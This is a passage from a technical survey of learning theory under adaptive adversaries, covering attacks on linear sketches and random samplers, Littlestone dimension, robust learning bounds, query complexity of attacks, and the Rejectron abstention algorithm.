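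Rapoport and colleagues proved that requiring queries to be concentrated allows only about n of them. They divide the possible data points into 1/w groups, draw one point from each group, and repeat each of these points wn times. With n = 10,000 and w = 1%, the dataset has 10,000 entries but only 100 different points. Each of the attacker's queries is 0 outside a single group, so its empirical average is always between 0 and 1%. This makes the query concentrated, but it can still reveal which point came from that group. A scoring attack like the one above recovers all 100 points in about 100², or 10,000, queries, ignoring logarithms. The attacker then submits a query that is 1 on the recovered points and 0 elsewhere. This query is also concentrated, because a fresh dataset would rarely contain those points, but its average on the actual dataset is 1.

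The attack works against any mechanism that adds independent noise from a fixed distribution to the empirical average, however much noise it adds. Rapoport and colleagues also proved that a suitable amount of noise allows about 1/w² queries, ignoring logarithms, if the probability of a bad fresh dataset is small enough. They compare the real mechanism with an imaginary one that adds the same noise to the population average, so it cannot overfit. For a concentrated query, the two averages usually differ by at most w, and the noise mostly hides this difference. The differences grow in proportion to w√k over k queries, so the two mechanisms remain hard to distinguish until k is about 1/w².

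When a test set contains near-duplicates, checking that each query would be accurate on a fresh test set is not enough to justify the n² figure. The proof covers only mechanisms that add noise, so a different kind of mechanism might do better than n.

### A known, well-spread population

Knowing more about the population can raise the limit far above n². *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) assumes that the mechanism can sample from a known reference distribution. The population is λ-dense if no data point is more than 1/λ times as likely in the population as in the reference distribution.

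Simulations and designed experiments can meet this condition, because the researcher knows how the inputs are generated and only the labels are unknown. The reference distribution then pairs each input with a label chosen by a fair coin flip. If the true label is a fixed function of the input, each correctly labelled input is twice as likely in the population as in the reference distribution, so λ is ½. The condition also holds if an unknown filter keeps at least a fraction λ of the records from a known population.

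Huh's mechanism predicts each answer from the reference distribution and a list of earlier corrections. It compares the prediction with the sample and adds a new correction only if the prediction is too far off. There can be at most about 1/(λα²) corrections, however many queries the analyst asks. A record of when they occurred and in which direction determines all the later queries, once the random choices of the mechanism and the analyst are fixed. The union bound over all such records gives a sample size of about

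log(k/α) / (λα⁴),

plus a smaller term for the failure probability. The argument resembles the one for the Ladder leaderboard, where few improvements meant few possible histories.

The mechanism is efficient, and the data it requires grows only with the logarithm of k, but the factor 1/α⁴ makes that requirement large when α is small. At a tolerance of 10 points and λ = ½, comparing the formulas without constants suggests that Huh's mechanism needs less data than classic noise only above about 14 million queries. For the mechanism of Gribelyuk and colleagues, the threshold is about 2 billion.

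Huh's result is consistent with the n² limit because the proofs of that limit use populations that are not dense relative to any reference distribution available to the mechanism. Each point contains a secret key that the mechanism does not have, and guessing keys at random would almost never produce a point in the population.

### Attacks on a fixed linear compression

A similar limit applies when the hidden object is a linear sketch instead of a dataset. A linear sketch compresses each input, a long list of numbers, into a much shorter list of r numbers by multiplying it by a fixed matrix. The standard use is to estimate the input's Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates). If the matrix is random and all the inputs are fixed in advance, a sketch can give accurate estimates for a number of inputs that is exponential in r. An adaptive attacker can use the estimates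 for earlier inputs to search for inputs whose norm can't be recovered from the sketch.

*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, October 2026) proves that about r² queries are enough to force errors at constant accuracy, for every matrix and every rule that turns the sketch into an answer. This holds even when the responder, the party who produces the answers, has every advantage except direct access to the current input. The responder knows the matrix, the attack, the full history and the distribution of the next input, has unlimited computing power, and can change its rule after every query. The attacker sees only the answers.

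Each query combines a signal in one coordinate with random noise in 40r others. The attacker keeps the total noise nearly constant, so the length of the input depends almost entirely on the signal. An accurate responder must tell strong signals from weak ones. But the sketch mixes the signal with the noise, and noise along one direction, unknown to the attacker, makes the signal look stronger or weaker than it is. The responder therefore answers "high" slightly more often when the noise points one way along this direction than when it points the other way.

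The attacker multiplies each noise vector by +1 after a high answer and by −1 after a low one, then adds up the results. As in the majority-vote attack, this combines many weak hints into a useful one. In the next round, the attacker puts more of the noise in the direction indicated by the sum. The true lengths remain as easy to tell apart as before, but the noise increasingly hides the signal in the sketch. With probability at least 90%, the attack finds a round in which close to half of the answers are wrong, about the same error rate as random guessing.

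A responder can delay the attack by letting its answers depend on irrelevant parts of the sketch, which pulls the sum in misleading directions. Cohen and Stemmer's general attack handles this with only a logarithmic factor more queries than their attack on responders that use just the best estimate of the signal, but it requires many more rounds, about r log r instead of log r.

The attack needs fewer queries when the answers are more accurate. An attacker aiming for relative errors of order α needs about r + α²r² queries, ignoring logarithms. With r = 1,000, this is about a million queries at constant accuracy but a few thousand at an accuracy of 3%. Gribelyuk and colleagues built a fixed sketch with r of order 1/α² that keeps a record of earlier queries and can answer about 1/α² adaptive queries, which matches the number the attack needs at that size.

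### Defending a learned representation

Cohen and Stemmer relate their result to models in which a fixed linear layer compresses the input and later layers make a prediction from the compressed input. A developer might retrain only the later layers whenever the inputs change, or might add noise to the outputs, round them or clip them. In the setting of the theorem, these measures only change the responder's rule, so none can raise the limit above about r². The errors come from information that the compression discards and later layers cannot restore.

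Such defences can still be worth having, because an attack may succeed much sooner without one. With r = 4,096, r² is about 17 million queries. If a system limits each user to a few thousand queries, an attacker might never reach that number without pooling many accounts.

The theorem is about estimating lengths, and the attacker can submit any list of real numbers. A deployed model may accept only text or images, and its representation is usually nonlinear. Cohen and Stemmer leave open whether similar attacks work on nonlinear representations. The attack also requires the compression to discard enough information. If an attacker could use only r known coordinates, the responder could use a suitable matrix to reconstruct every input exactly and answer without error. The attack finds a distribution of artificial inputs on which the answers are often wrong, so the model's error on ordinary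 inputs may be unchanged.

The theorem also assumes that the compression stays fixed throughout the attack. Cohen and Stemmer suggest replacing it from time to time, so that what the attacker has learned about the old one becomes less useful. They have not tested this on a learned model. For streaming data, however, *Adaptively Robust Resettable Streaming* (Cohen, Gribelyuk and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms that get past the quadratic limit by drawing new random bits as the data arrives and hiding them with noise.

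## When the adversary chooses the data one item at a time

In most of the attacks so far, the data came from a fixed population and the adversary chose only the queries. But some systems influence the data they collect. For example, an online store recommends products based on a sample of past purchases, and its recommendations change what people buy next. In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) asked whether a random sample can still represent a stream of data when an adversary chooses each item after seeing the sample so far.

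Their game has N rounds. In each round the adversary submits an item, the sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and the adversary then sees the whole current sample. They studied two common samplers:

- Bernoulli sampling keeps each item with a fixed probability p.
- Reservoir sampling always holds n items. It keeps the first n, then admits the i-th item with probability n/i and discards a random old item to make room.

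Let R be a family of sets of possible items, fixed before the stream begins. A sample is representative if, for every set in R, the fraction of the sample that lies in the set is within α of the fraction of the stream that does. For numbers, a natural family is the prefixes, each of which contains all values up to some limit. A sample that represents every prefix has roughly the same median and percentiles as the stream. For labelled examples, R could contain one set for each model, made up of the examples that model gets wrong. Each model's error rate on a representative sample is then within α of its error rate on the stream.

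If the stream is fixed in advance, the sample size depends on the VC dimension of R, which is 1 for prefixes. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 1,060 random items are enough to represent every prefix by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, regardless of the length of the stream or the number of possible values.

### The bisection attack

An adaptive adversary can make a much larger sample useless. Suppose the items are numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary starts with this whole range and repeats two steps:

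1. Submit the midpoint of the current range.
2. If the sampler keeps it, continue with the upper half of the range. If not, continue with the lower half.

Suppose the sampler rejects 0.5, keeps 0.25 and rejects 0.375. The range is now 0.25 to 0.375, so the next item is 0.3125, which is above the only item kept and below both rejected ones. In every round, the new item is likewise larger than everything the sampler has kept and smaller than everything it has rejected, so a Bernoulli sample always ends up containing exactly the smallest items in the stream. If it contains 10,000 of a million items, its median is only about the 5,000th smallest in the stream.

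Reservoir sampling does slightly better because it later discards some of the items it admitted. Over a million items, a reservoir of size 10,000 admits about 56,000. These are the smallest items in the stream, and the final sample is a subset of them. One prefix therefore contains the whole sample but only 5.6% of the stream.

The attack needs extremely precise numbers, since every round adds a binary digit. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev reduce the precision needed by dividing the range unevenly. If the sampler keeps 1% of items, the adversary submits a number 99% of the way up the range. The sampler will probably reject it, and a rejection removes only the top 1% of the range. For a million items, the attack then needs about 81,000 binary digits instead of a million. With ordinary 64-bit numbers, the adversary would still run out of new values after about 800 items, when the sampler would have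 kept only about eight.

### Why a larger sample is safe

The limited number of values also makes a defence possible. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev proved that both samplers are safe against every adaptive strategy if the sample is large enough relative to the logarithm of the number of sets in R.

If the stream is fixed in advance, so is the number of items it contains from a given set A, and a Chernoff bound limits the probability that the number sampled is far from its expected value. This bound doesn't apply to an adaptive adversary, who can make the number of items from A depend on the sampler's decisions, for example by sending items from A until the sampler happens to have kept too many and then stopping.

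For Bernoulli sampling, the proof follows the quantity

W = (items from A kept so far) − p × (items from A submitted so far).

An item outside A leaves W unchanged. An item from A raises W by 1 − p with probability p and lowers it by p with probability 1 − p, so the expected change is zero. The adversary must decide whether the next item belongs to A before the sampler makes its random choice, so W is a martingale under any strategy.

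Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to martingales. If W starts at 0 and no step is larger than c, then after N steps

P(W ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2Nc²)).

Azuma's inequality is too weak for sampling. Suppose the sampler keeps about 15,300 of a million items and α is 0.05. An excess of α corresponds to t = 765, and the inequality gives an upper bound of 75% on its probability. The bound is this loose because it allows every step to have size 1, although more than 98% of the steps have size at most about 0.015.

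Freedman's inequality (1975) takes this into account. Let V be an upper limit on the sum of the variances of the steps, each calculated given the past. Then

P(W ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2V + 2ct/3)).

Here V is at most 15,300, and the bound falls from 75% to less than one in 100 million.

For reservoir sampling, the difference between A's share of the sample and its share of the stream is not itself a martingale. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev showed that it becomes one when multiplied by i, the number of items so far. The size of the i-th step and its variance are both at most i/n, so the variances add up to about N²/(2n). A final gap of α corresponds to t = αN. When these values go into Freedman's inequality, N cancels, leaving

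P(gap for A ≥ α) ≤ 2 exp(−α²n/2).

The union bound over all sets in R then gives a sufficient reservoir size of

n = 2(ln|R| + ln(2/δ)) / α².

This covers even an adversary whose whole strategy is aimed at a single set.

With a million possible values, there are a million prefixes. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 15,300 items, compared with 1,060 for a stream fixed in advance. The difference is partly due to a loose constant, and keeping the exact terms in Freedman's inequality reduces 15,300 to about 7,900. For 64-bit numbers, the formula gives about 39,700 items. The stream can be any length.

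A sample can be representative at the end of the stream but not earlier. To keep a reservoir representative throughout, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev apply the bound at about (ln N)/α checkpoints, close enough together that neither the stream nor the sample can change much between them. Up to a constant factor, this adds only ln(1/α) + ln ln N to the sum in the formula. For a billion items, ln ln N is about 3.

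### What the adversary may know

The sampler does not need to hide its sample, as long as its future random choices remain unpredictable. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, point out that this is a "white-box" model, in which the adversary sees the algorithm's full internal state. A sampler's past choices reveal nothing about the next one, whereas a linear sketch reuses the same random matrix for every answer. But an adversary who knows the seed of the sampler's random number generator could submit items from A exactly when the sampler is about to keep them.

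Deterministic summaries of a stream avoid this risk. If a deterministic method works for every fixed stream, it also works against an adaptive adversary, because the adversary could have calculated all the method's decisions beforehand. But these methods tend to be more complicated, and they have to read every item, while a sampler can ignore most of them.

Some systems sample data simply by dividing it at random. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev give the example of a database that assigns each incoming query at random to one of K servers, so that each server receives a Bernoulli sample of the queries with p = 1/K. If the samples are large enough, they are all representative of the full set of queries, even when users change their queries in response to the system. The same applies to machine learning systems that divide a stream of training data at random among several processors.

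### Littlestone dimension

Replacing ln|R| with the VC dimension would make the formula false. Prefixes have VC dimension 1, but Ben-Eliezer and Yogev proved that for a large enough set of possible values, their attack defeats any reservoir smaller than a constant times ln|R|/ln N. The usual VC argument uses a union bound over the ways the sets in R can label a fixed collection of items. Here the items depend on the sampler's random choices, so there is no fixed list of labellings.

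However, a sample size based on ln|R| can be much larger than necessary. Suppose the goal is to find items that make up a large part of the stream, such as the most active addresses on a network. Each set in R then contains a single item. ln|R| is about 89 for 128-bit addresses and infinite for infinitely many possible items, but a sample of moderate size is still safe.

Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that the Littlestone dimension determines which families are safe. Nick Littlestone introduced this quantity in 1988 to study online learning. It can be defined by a guessing game. In each round, the adversary names an item and a learner guesses whether it belongs to an unknown set from R. The adversary may declare the guess wrong as long as at least one set in R fits all the answers so far. The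 Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the adversary can force even the best learner to make.

The eight prefixes of the numbers 1 to 7, including the empty one, have Littlestone dimension 3. The adversary first asks whether 4 is in the set. If the learner guesses that it is, the adversary says it is not, which leaves the four prefixes that end before 4. The adversary then asks about 2, and finally about 1 or 3, contradicting the learner each time. The learner has made three mistakes, and only one prefix is left. A learner who always guesses with the majority of the remaining prefixes never makes more than three mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those prefixes.

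| Family | VC dimension | Logarithm of the number of sets | Littlestone dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes of a million values | 1 | 13.8 | 19 |
| Prefixes of 64-bit numbers | 1 | 44.4 | 64 |
| Prefixes of all real numbers from 0 to 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Single 128-bit addresses | 1 | 88.7 | 1 |

For single addresses, the learner can always guess "not in the set". The first mistake reveals the address, so there is never a second.

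The VC dimension corresponds to a version of the game in which the adversary must name all the items in advance. Choosing them one at a time can only help the adversary, so the VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension, as Dogariu and Yu (2023) note in *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning*.

Alon and colleagues turn the guessing game into an attack on any sampler that never discards what it has kept. The adversary submits the items of the game and treats each one the sampler keeps as outside the unknown set and each one it rejects as inside. If the Littlestone dimension is d, after d items some set in R contains everything the sampler rejected and nothing it kept. If a sampler keeps 5 of 19 items, this set contains 74% of the stream and none of the sample. The bisection attack is the same strategy with "inside" and "outside" swapped. If d is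 infinite, the adversary can continue the attack indefinitely, so no fixed sample size is safe.

If the Littlestone dimension d is finite, a sample size of order (d + ln(1/δ))/α² is enough. Proving a bound like this requires a list of classification rules that is fixed before the stream begins. Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz had found a suitable list in 2009. Some learner makes at most d mistakes, whichever set in R is the right one. Reversing its guesses in exactly the rounds where it is wrong would make them match that set on every item. Each choice of at most d rounds to reverse therefore defines a rule for classifying items as they arrive, and together these rules cover every set in R on every possible stream. For each rule the discrepancy is a martingale, so a union bound can be taken over the rules. The number of rules is at most the Sauer–Shelah bound on the number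 of labellings, with d in place of the VC dimension.

This argument alone gives a sample size that is too large by a logarithmic factor. Alon and colleagues removed that factor with a more elaborate proof, but they did not work out the constant in their bound. For a finite family, the formula with ln|R| is therefore still the one to use to calculate an actual sample size.

### From regret to population error

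The same tools apply when a model learns from a sequence of examples. In online prediction, the learner sees an input, predicts its label and then finds out the true label. An adversary may choose both the inputs and the labels. The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number made by the best fixed model in some class, chosen in hindsight for the same sequence.

If some model in the class is always right, a good learner makes at most d mistakes on a sequence of any length, where d is the Littlestone dimension of the class. If no model is perfect, Alon and colleagues proved that the best possible expected regret after n rounds is of order √(dn), so the learner's average error rate exceeds that of the best fixed model by about √(d/n). Neither result assumes anything about where the data comes from.

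A regret bound covers only the examples the learner has seen. To draw conclusions about fresh inputs, we need the examples to be independent draws from a population. The t-th model an online learner produces depends only on the first t − 1 examples, so given those examples, its expected error on the t-th example equals its population error. If we add up the differences between each model's population error and its actual error (0 or 1) on the next example, the running total is a martingale with steps of at most 1.

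Orabona (2019), in the textbook *Online Learning*, combines this with the regret bound in three steps:

1. By Azuma's inequality, the average population error of the n models exceeds their average error on the sequence by at most √(2 ln(2/δ)/n), except with probability δ/2.
2. By the definition of regret, the average error on the sequence is at most that of any fixed model in the class plus regret/n.
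3. Take the model with the lowest population error. It does not depend on the sample, so its average error on the sequence exceeds its population error by at most √(2 ln(2/δ)/n), except with probability δ/2.

With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

average population error ≤ lowest population error in the class + regret/n + 2√(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 5.4 percentage points. With a million examples it is 0.54 points.

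Freedman's inequality gives a much better bound than Azuma's when mistakes are rare. Suppose the right model is one of a million thresholds, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. After 10,000 examples, Azuma's inequality bounds the average population error by 2.6%, nearly all of which is the allowance for chance. A version of Freedman's inequality reduces the bound to about 0.4%, because the variance of each step is at most the current model's population error. However, *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) explains that in the worst case the variance term still shrinks only like 1/√n, unless a further condition limits the variance.

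Researchers still use this method for new problems. Both *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) and *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) use Freedman's inequality to turn online learning guarantees into high-probability guarantees for models that answer questions with more than one correct answer.

The bound applies to the average error of all n models, so it does not guarantee that the last one is good. If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, averaging the parameters gives a single model that is at least as good as the average. The plain error rate is not convex, but a majority vote of the models has at most twice their average error, because the vote is wrong only when at least half of them are. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Claudio Gentile (2008) instead select one model from the series using its observed errors plus a penalty. A survey also called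 *Online Learning* (2018) describes this method.

### What must still be random

The randomness comes from the sampler's decisions in the sampling game, where the adversary chooses the data, and from the examples in the conversion from regret to error. In the conversion, an adversary could choose the models, as it could with fresh data for every check, provided the next example stays unpredictable. However, the regret might then be large.

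The argument fails if the data is used for training more than once, because later models are then tested on examples they were already trained on. Orabona distinguishes a single pass through the data, which works towards low population error, from repeated random draws from the same dataset, which work only towards low error on that dataset.

If an adversary chooses the examples, the regret bound still holds, but the conversion does not. Suppose spammers write every message to get past the current version of a filter. A learner with low regret will make only a few more mistakes on those messages than the best fixed filter would have made, but the best fixed filter may also do badly on them. The messages are also not a random sample from any population, so the learner can't use them to estimate an error rate.

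## Learning guarantees for altered or arbitrary test inputs

A spammer who cannot change a filter's training data can still rewrite a message until the filter lets it through. In this setting, the training examples are drawn at random, and the adversary controls only the inputs to the trained model. A low population error offers little protection, because it is an average over unaltered inputs.

One way to extend the guarantee is to limit how the adversary may change each input. For each input x, let U(x) be the set of inputs that the adversary may substitute for it. If x is an image, U(x) might contain every image that differs from x by at most a small amount in each pixel. The robust error of a model f is the probability, over a random input x with true label y, that f(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x).

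For a finite class of models, the earlier bounds apply unchanged. A model f scores 1 on a sampled example if some allowed alteration makes f wrong, and 0 otherwise. If the tester chose f before drawing the sample, the scores are independent and their expected value is the robust error, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With the union bound, the tolerance for 1,000 models and 10,000 examples is again 2.3 points at δ = 0.05. The bound does not depend on the size of U(x) or on what the adversary knows. An adversary who has studied both the model and the sample can still only pick the worst allowed alteration of each input, which the score already accounts for.

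The hard part is computing the scores, because an attack on the model can miss an alteration that would cause an error. The average score from such a test estimates the error under that particular attack, which can be far below the robust error.

### When robust training fails

The usual way to train a robust model is to choose the model in a class with the lowest robust error on the sample. For infinite classes, the standard argument counts the ways the class can label the sample. But robust errors also depend on the labels the model gives to altered inputs, so there can be many more patterns of robust errors than labellings of the sample.

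Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, show that the VC dimension of the scores can be arbitrarily large even when the classifiers themselves have VC dimension at most 1. Their construction, shown here for ten inputs, requires that the inputs' sets of alterations do not overlap. Each of the 1,024 subsets of these inputs gets a classifier that labels everything positive except one alteration of each input in the subset, and no two classifiers share an exceptional point. The VC dimension is at most 1 because two exceptional points of the same classifier always get the same label, and no classifier labels exceptional points of two different classifiers negative. If the true label of all ten inputs is positive, each classifier fails robustly on exactly the inputs in its subset, so all 1,024 patterns of robust success and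 failure occur. The same construction works for any number of inputs.

A variant makes robust training fail. It uses 3m inputs and only the classifiers that have exceptions near exactly m of them. The population consists of 2m of these inputs, all equally likely and all positive. One classifier has its exceptions near the m inputs outside the population, so its robust error is zero. But m examples are not enough to determine which of the remaining inputs belong to the population, and every classifier the learner could return has exceptions near m inputs. Montasser and colleagues proved that for any learner that must return a classifier from the class, there is such a population on which the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. By combining these classes for every m, they obtained one class, still with a VC dimension of at most 1, for which no number of examples is enough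 for such a learner.

In this example, there is an easy solution outside the class: a model that always answers "positive" has no exceptions to exploit. Learning theorists call a learner proper if it always returns a model from the class and improper if it may return something else. The main result of Montasser and colleagues is that an improper learner can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension, whatever the sets U(x) are. If some model in the class has zero robust error, the learner works as follows:

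1. For every small subset of the sample, find a model in the class that is robustly right on that subset.
2. Combine some of these models into a majority vote, giving more weight at each step to altered inputs on which the current models do badly. Continue until more than half of the votes are right on every allowed alteration of every sampled input.
3. Thin out the vote until it depends on only a small number s of sampled examples.

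The guarantee then comes from a union bound over the choice of those s examples, which can be made in at most nˢ ways. For each choice, the other n − s examples are fresh data. A vote with robust error above α makes no robust mistakes on them with probability at most (1 − α)^(n−s). With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error is therefore at most

(s ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − s).

For s = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 9.3% with 10,000 examples and 1.2% with 100,000.

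Up to a constant factor, the required s is the product of the VC dimension d and the dual VC dimension, which reverses the roles of inputs and classifiers. For linear classifiers the dual dimension is of the same order as d, but in general the only known limit is 2^(d+1), so the required sample can grow exponentially with d. It is not known whether this exponential growth is necessary.

The computation is also infeasible, because step 1 takes on the order of n^d training runs, or about 10⁴⁴ for linear classifiers with ten features and 10,000 examples. The theorem shows that the data contains enough information to learn robustly, but it does not provide a usable algorithm. Montasser and colleagues suggest that practitioners try simpler ensembles of models, and they leave open whether neural networks need ensembles.

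Robust training within the class works if each input has at most K allowed alterations. Idan Attias, Aryeh Kontorovich and Yishay Mansour showed in 2018 that a sample size proportional to K log K is enough. The improper learner reduces this factor to roughly log K, which is about 14 when K is one million.

### The correct label of an altered input

The definition of robust error above assumes that an alteration never changes the correct label. This is reasonable for a photograph of a dog with slightly different pixels, but a few strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, instead compares the model's answer with the correct label of the altered input. The two definitions have different weaknesses:

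| | Label of the original input | Correct label of the altered input |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error of the true rule | Can be as high as 100% | Always zero |
| Score of a model on a labelled example | The tester can compute it | Requires labels that the sample does not contain |
| Best model if the adversary may substitute any input | A constant answer | The true rule |

Under the second definition, learning is impossible even in very simple cases. Suppose inputs are strings of bits, and the correct label is either always the first bit or always the second. In the population, the first two bits are always equal, so both rules perfectly fit samples of any size. If an adversary flips one of these bits, the rules disagree on the new input, and any model's prediction is wrong under one of them. The robust error is therefore at least 50% for at least one of the rules, even though the population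 error can be zero.

Gourdeau generalises this argument to show that if the population can be anything and the adversary can flip even one bit, the only efficiently learnable classes are trivial ones, which contain either a single rule or two rules that disagree on every input. This is consistent with the positive result of Montasser and colleagues, which only guarantees an error close to that of the best model in the class. In the two-bit example, if 0 and 1 are equally common, every model has a robust error of at least 50% under their definition.

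Restricting the population helps only against a weak adversary. Suppose all bit strings are equally likely and the correct label is positive when certain bits are all 1. Gourdeau proved that if the adversary can flip b bits, the number of examples needed grows almost as fast as 2^(2b).

Suppose the adversary can flip up to b = 10 bits of an input, and two rules each require a different set of 20 bits to be 1. A random input satisfies a given rule with probability of about one in a million, so a sample of 100,000 inputs has an 83% chance of containing none that satisfies either rule. In that case, the learner cannot tell the rules apart. For about 83% of inputs, the adversary can satisfy one rule and not the other within its ten flips. The learner's robust error is therefore at least 41% under one of the rules.

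If the adversary can flip only about log n bits of a string of length n, a reasonable number of examples is enough. The learner can identify short rules exactly, and long rules are so hard to satisfy that the adversary can rarely create a positive input. This result also covers populations with some dependence between bits, as long as flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor.

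A more powerful source of labels can remove the need for such conditions. Gourdeau studies a local version of the equivalence query, in which the learner checks whether its model is right everywhere within a certain distance of a training example and gets a counterexample if it is not. Robust learning becomes possible for any population if this distance equals the adversary's limit, but remains impossible for many classes if the distance is even slightly shorter.

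### How many queries an attacker needs

Robust error assumes an attacker who knows the model completely. An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the labels must first find out where the model is wrong. Głuch and Urbanke (2020) asked how many queries this takes in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*.

The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the population, the true labels and the training algorithm, but not the training sample. After q queries, each of which may depend on earlier answers, the attacker must commit to a rule for altering every future input. The attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half of the robust error. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker succeeds with probability at least 99% over the training sample.

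A lower limit on q follows from counting sequences of answers, as for the majority-vote attack: q yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 2^q different alteration rules. If each fixed rule works against a newly trained model with probability at most w, the attacker succeeds with probability at most 2^q·w. Therefore

q ≥ log₂(0.99/w).

If w is one in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Models whose mistakes vary unpredictably from one training sample to another have a small w and are harder to attack.

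How much this helps depends on the learning algorithm. In one of Głuch and Urbanke's examples, the two classes lie on parallel line segments. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so an attacker who finds its boundary near one point learns almost nothing about the boundary elsewhere. The number of queries an attack needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. If the classifier's boundary is a straight line instead, Głuch and Urbanke expect a constant number of queries to be enough, because the attacker can find two points on the line by binary search and draw the rest.

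They also considered quadratic neural networks that separate two concentric spheres in d dimensions. They proved a lower limit of order d for a simplified model of the network's errors and conjecture that it holds for the real network. An attack with about d² queries should be possible, since the boundary is an ellipsoid and about d² numbers describe it. (In the proofs for nearest neighbours and the simplified network, the attacker must achieve a particular fixed fraction of the robust error, which need not be half.)

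Another of their lower bounds on the number of attack queries increases as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose the population error is at most p, the robust error is at least R, and a newly trained model misclassifies any given relevant input with probability at most Cp. The attacker then needs at least log₂(R/(3Cp)) queries. In earlier experiments on concentric spheres, a network had an estimated population error of 10⁻²⁰ and a robust error of about one half. Even with C = 1, these values give a bound of only 64 queries, which an attacker could submit in seconds.

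Głuch and Urbanke also describe a randomised defence that works with any classifier and at most doubles its population error. An attacker then needs on the order of g/(r√d) queries, where g is the distance between the classes, r is the largest allowed alteration and d is the number of dimensions. Ignoring the constant, an attacker in 10,000 dimensions needs at least 1,000 queries only if r is at most g/100,000. These results show that limiting queries can protect a model that would be vulnerable to a fully informed attacker, but the number of queries an attacker provably needs is either small or established only for artificial tasks.

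### Why arbitrary inputs require abstention

Real attackers often do not try to keep their changes small. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of people who get explicit images past filters with conspicuous tricks, such as covering part of the picture with a large coloured rectangle. If the adversary may submit any input, a model that always answers can have no useful error guarantee unless it is right everywhere, since the adversary can keep submitting one input it knows the model gets wrong. Whole regions of inputs may also be missing from the training sample, which then gives no indication of their correct labels.

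Repetition would not be a problem if the adversary had to draw mistakes at random, as Głuch and Urbanke assume in their later work on equivalence queries, but a real attacker has no reason to do so. The alternative is to let the model abstain. A model that always abstains never makes a mistake, so a useful guarantee must also limit unnecessary abstentions.

Abstention alone is still not enough. Suppose the true rule labels a number positive only if it lies inside some unknown interval, and all the training examples are negative. The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training examples. A model that must decide in advance where to abstain would need to abstain in every gap, which covers almost every new input.

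The learner can limit its mistakes if it sees the test inputs, without their labels, before deciding. It can then abstain only in gaps that contain more than, for example, 50 test inputs and answer "negative" everywhere else. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 50 mistakes. If an adversary tries to multiply a mistake by submitting the same input thousands of times, the gap containing that input exceeds the threshold and the learner abstains there.

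### Rejecting inputs on which good models disagree

Goldwasser and colleagues turned this idea into a general algorithm called Rejectron. It takes n labelled training examples, n unlabelled test inputs and a tolerance α, and assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class of VC dimension d. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a model f that makes no mistakes on the training examples.
2. Look for another model in the class that agrees with f on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction α of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
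3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two models disagree and repeat step 2.
4. If there is none, stop and use f to label all the inputs that remain.

The true rule is one of the models that step 2 considers, since it also fits every training example. When the algorithm stops, f and the true rule disagree on at most a fraction α of the test inputs, so f makes at most αn mistakes. This holds for any test set, even one that the adversary chose with full knowledge of f and the algorithm.

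Unnecessary rejections are rare for a different reason. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and every round removes more than a fraction α of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/α rounds. A region that so few models define and that contains no training examples is unlikely to contain many natural inputs, by the same kind of argument that bounds population error for a class of finite VC dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ, both the errors on the test set and the rejections of natural inputs are at most

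√((2d/n) log₂(2n)) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

when α has this value. For intervals, which have d = 2, the limit is 7.6% with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. For linear classifiers with ten features, it is 17.8% with 10,000 examples and 2.1% with a million.

The limit shrinks like √(d/n), whereas the error in ordinary learning with a perfect model in the class shrinks like d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the slower rate is unavoidable. Reducing α makes errors rarer but allows more rounds, which complicates the rejected region, so the learner rejects more natural inputs. To keep both the error rate and the rejection rate on natural inputs below α, a learner needs on the order of d/α² training examples and as many test inputs.

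The guarantee counts mistakes as a fraction of all test inputs, including the rejected ones. A limit of 7.6% allows up to 760 mistakes among 10,000 test inputs, so if the adversary causes Rejectron to reject 9,000 of them, 760 of the remaining 1,000 answers could be wrong. Rejectron rejects at most the stated share of natural inputs plus the share that the adversary replaced, so there is no useful limit on total rejections when the adversary controls most of the test set.

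The algorithm also needs test inputs in batches. A content filter that must answer immediately could run Rejectron once a day to flag suspicious images for later inspection. The true rule must stay the same between training and testing, and noisy labels weaken the guarantee. If the best model in the class is wrong on a fraction η of both the training and the test populations, no method can guarantee a sum of error and rejection rates below the order of √η. When η is 1%, this limit is about 10%, ignoring constants.

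### Abstaining until the answer is certain

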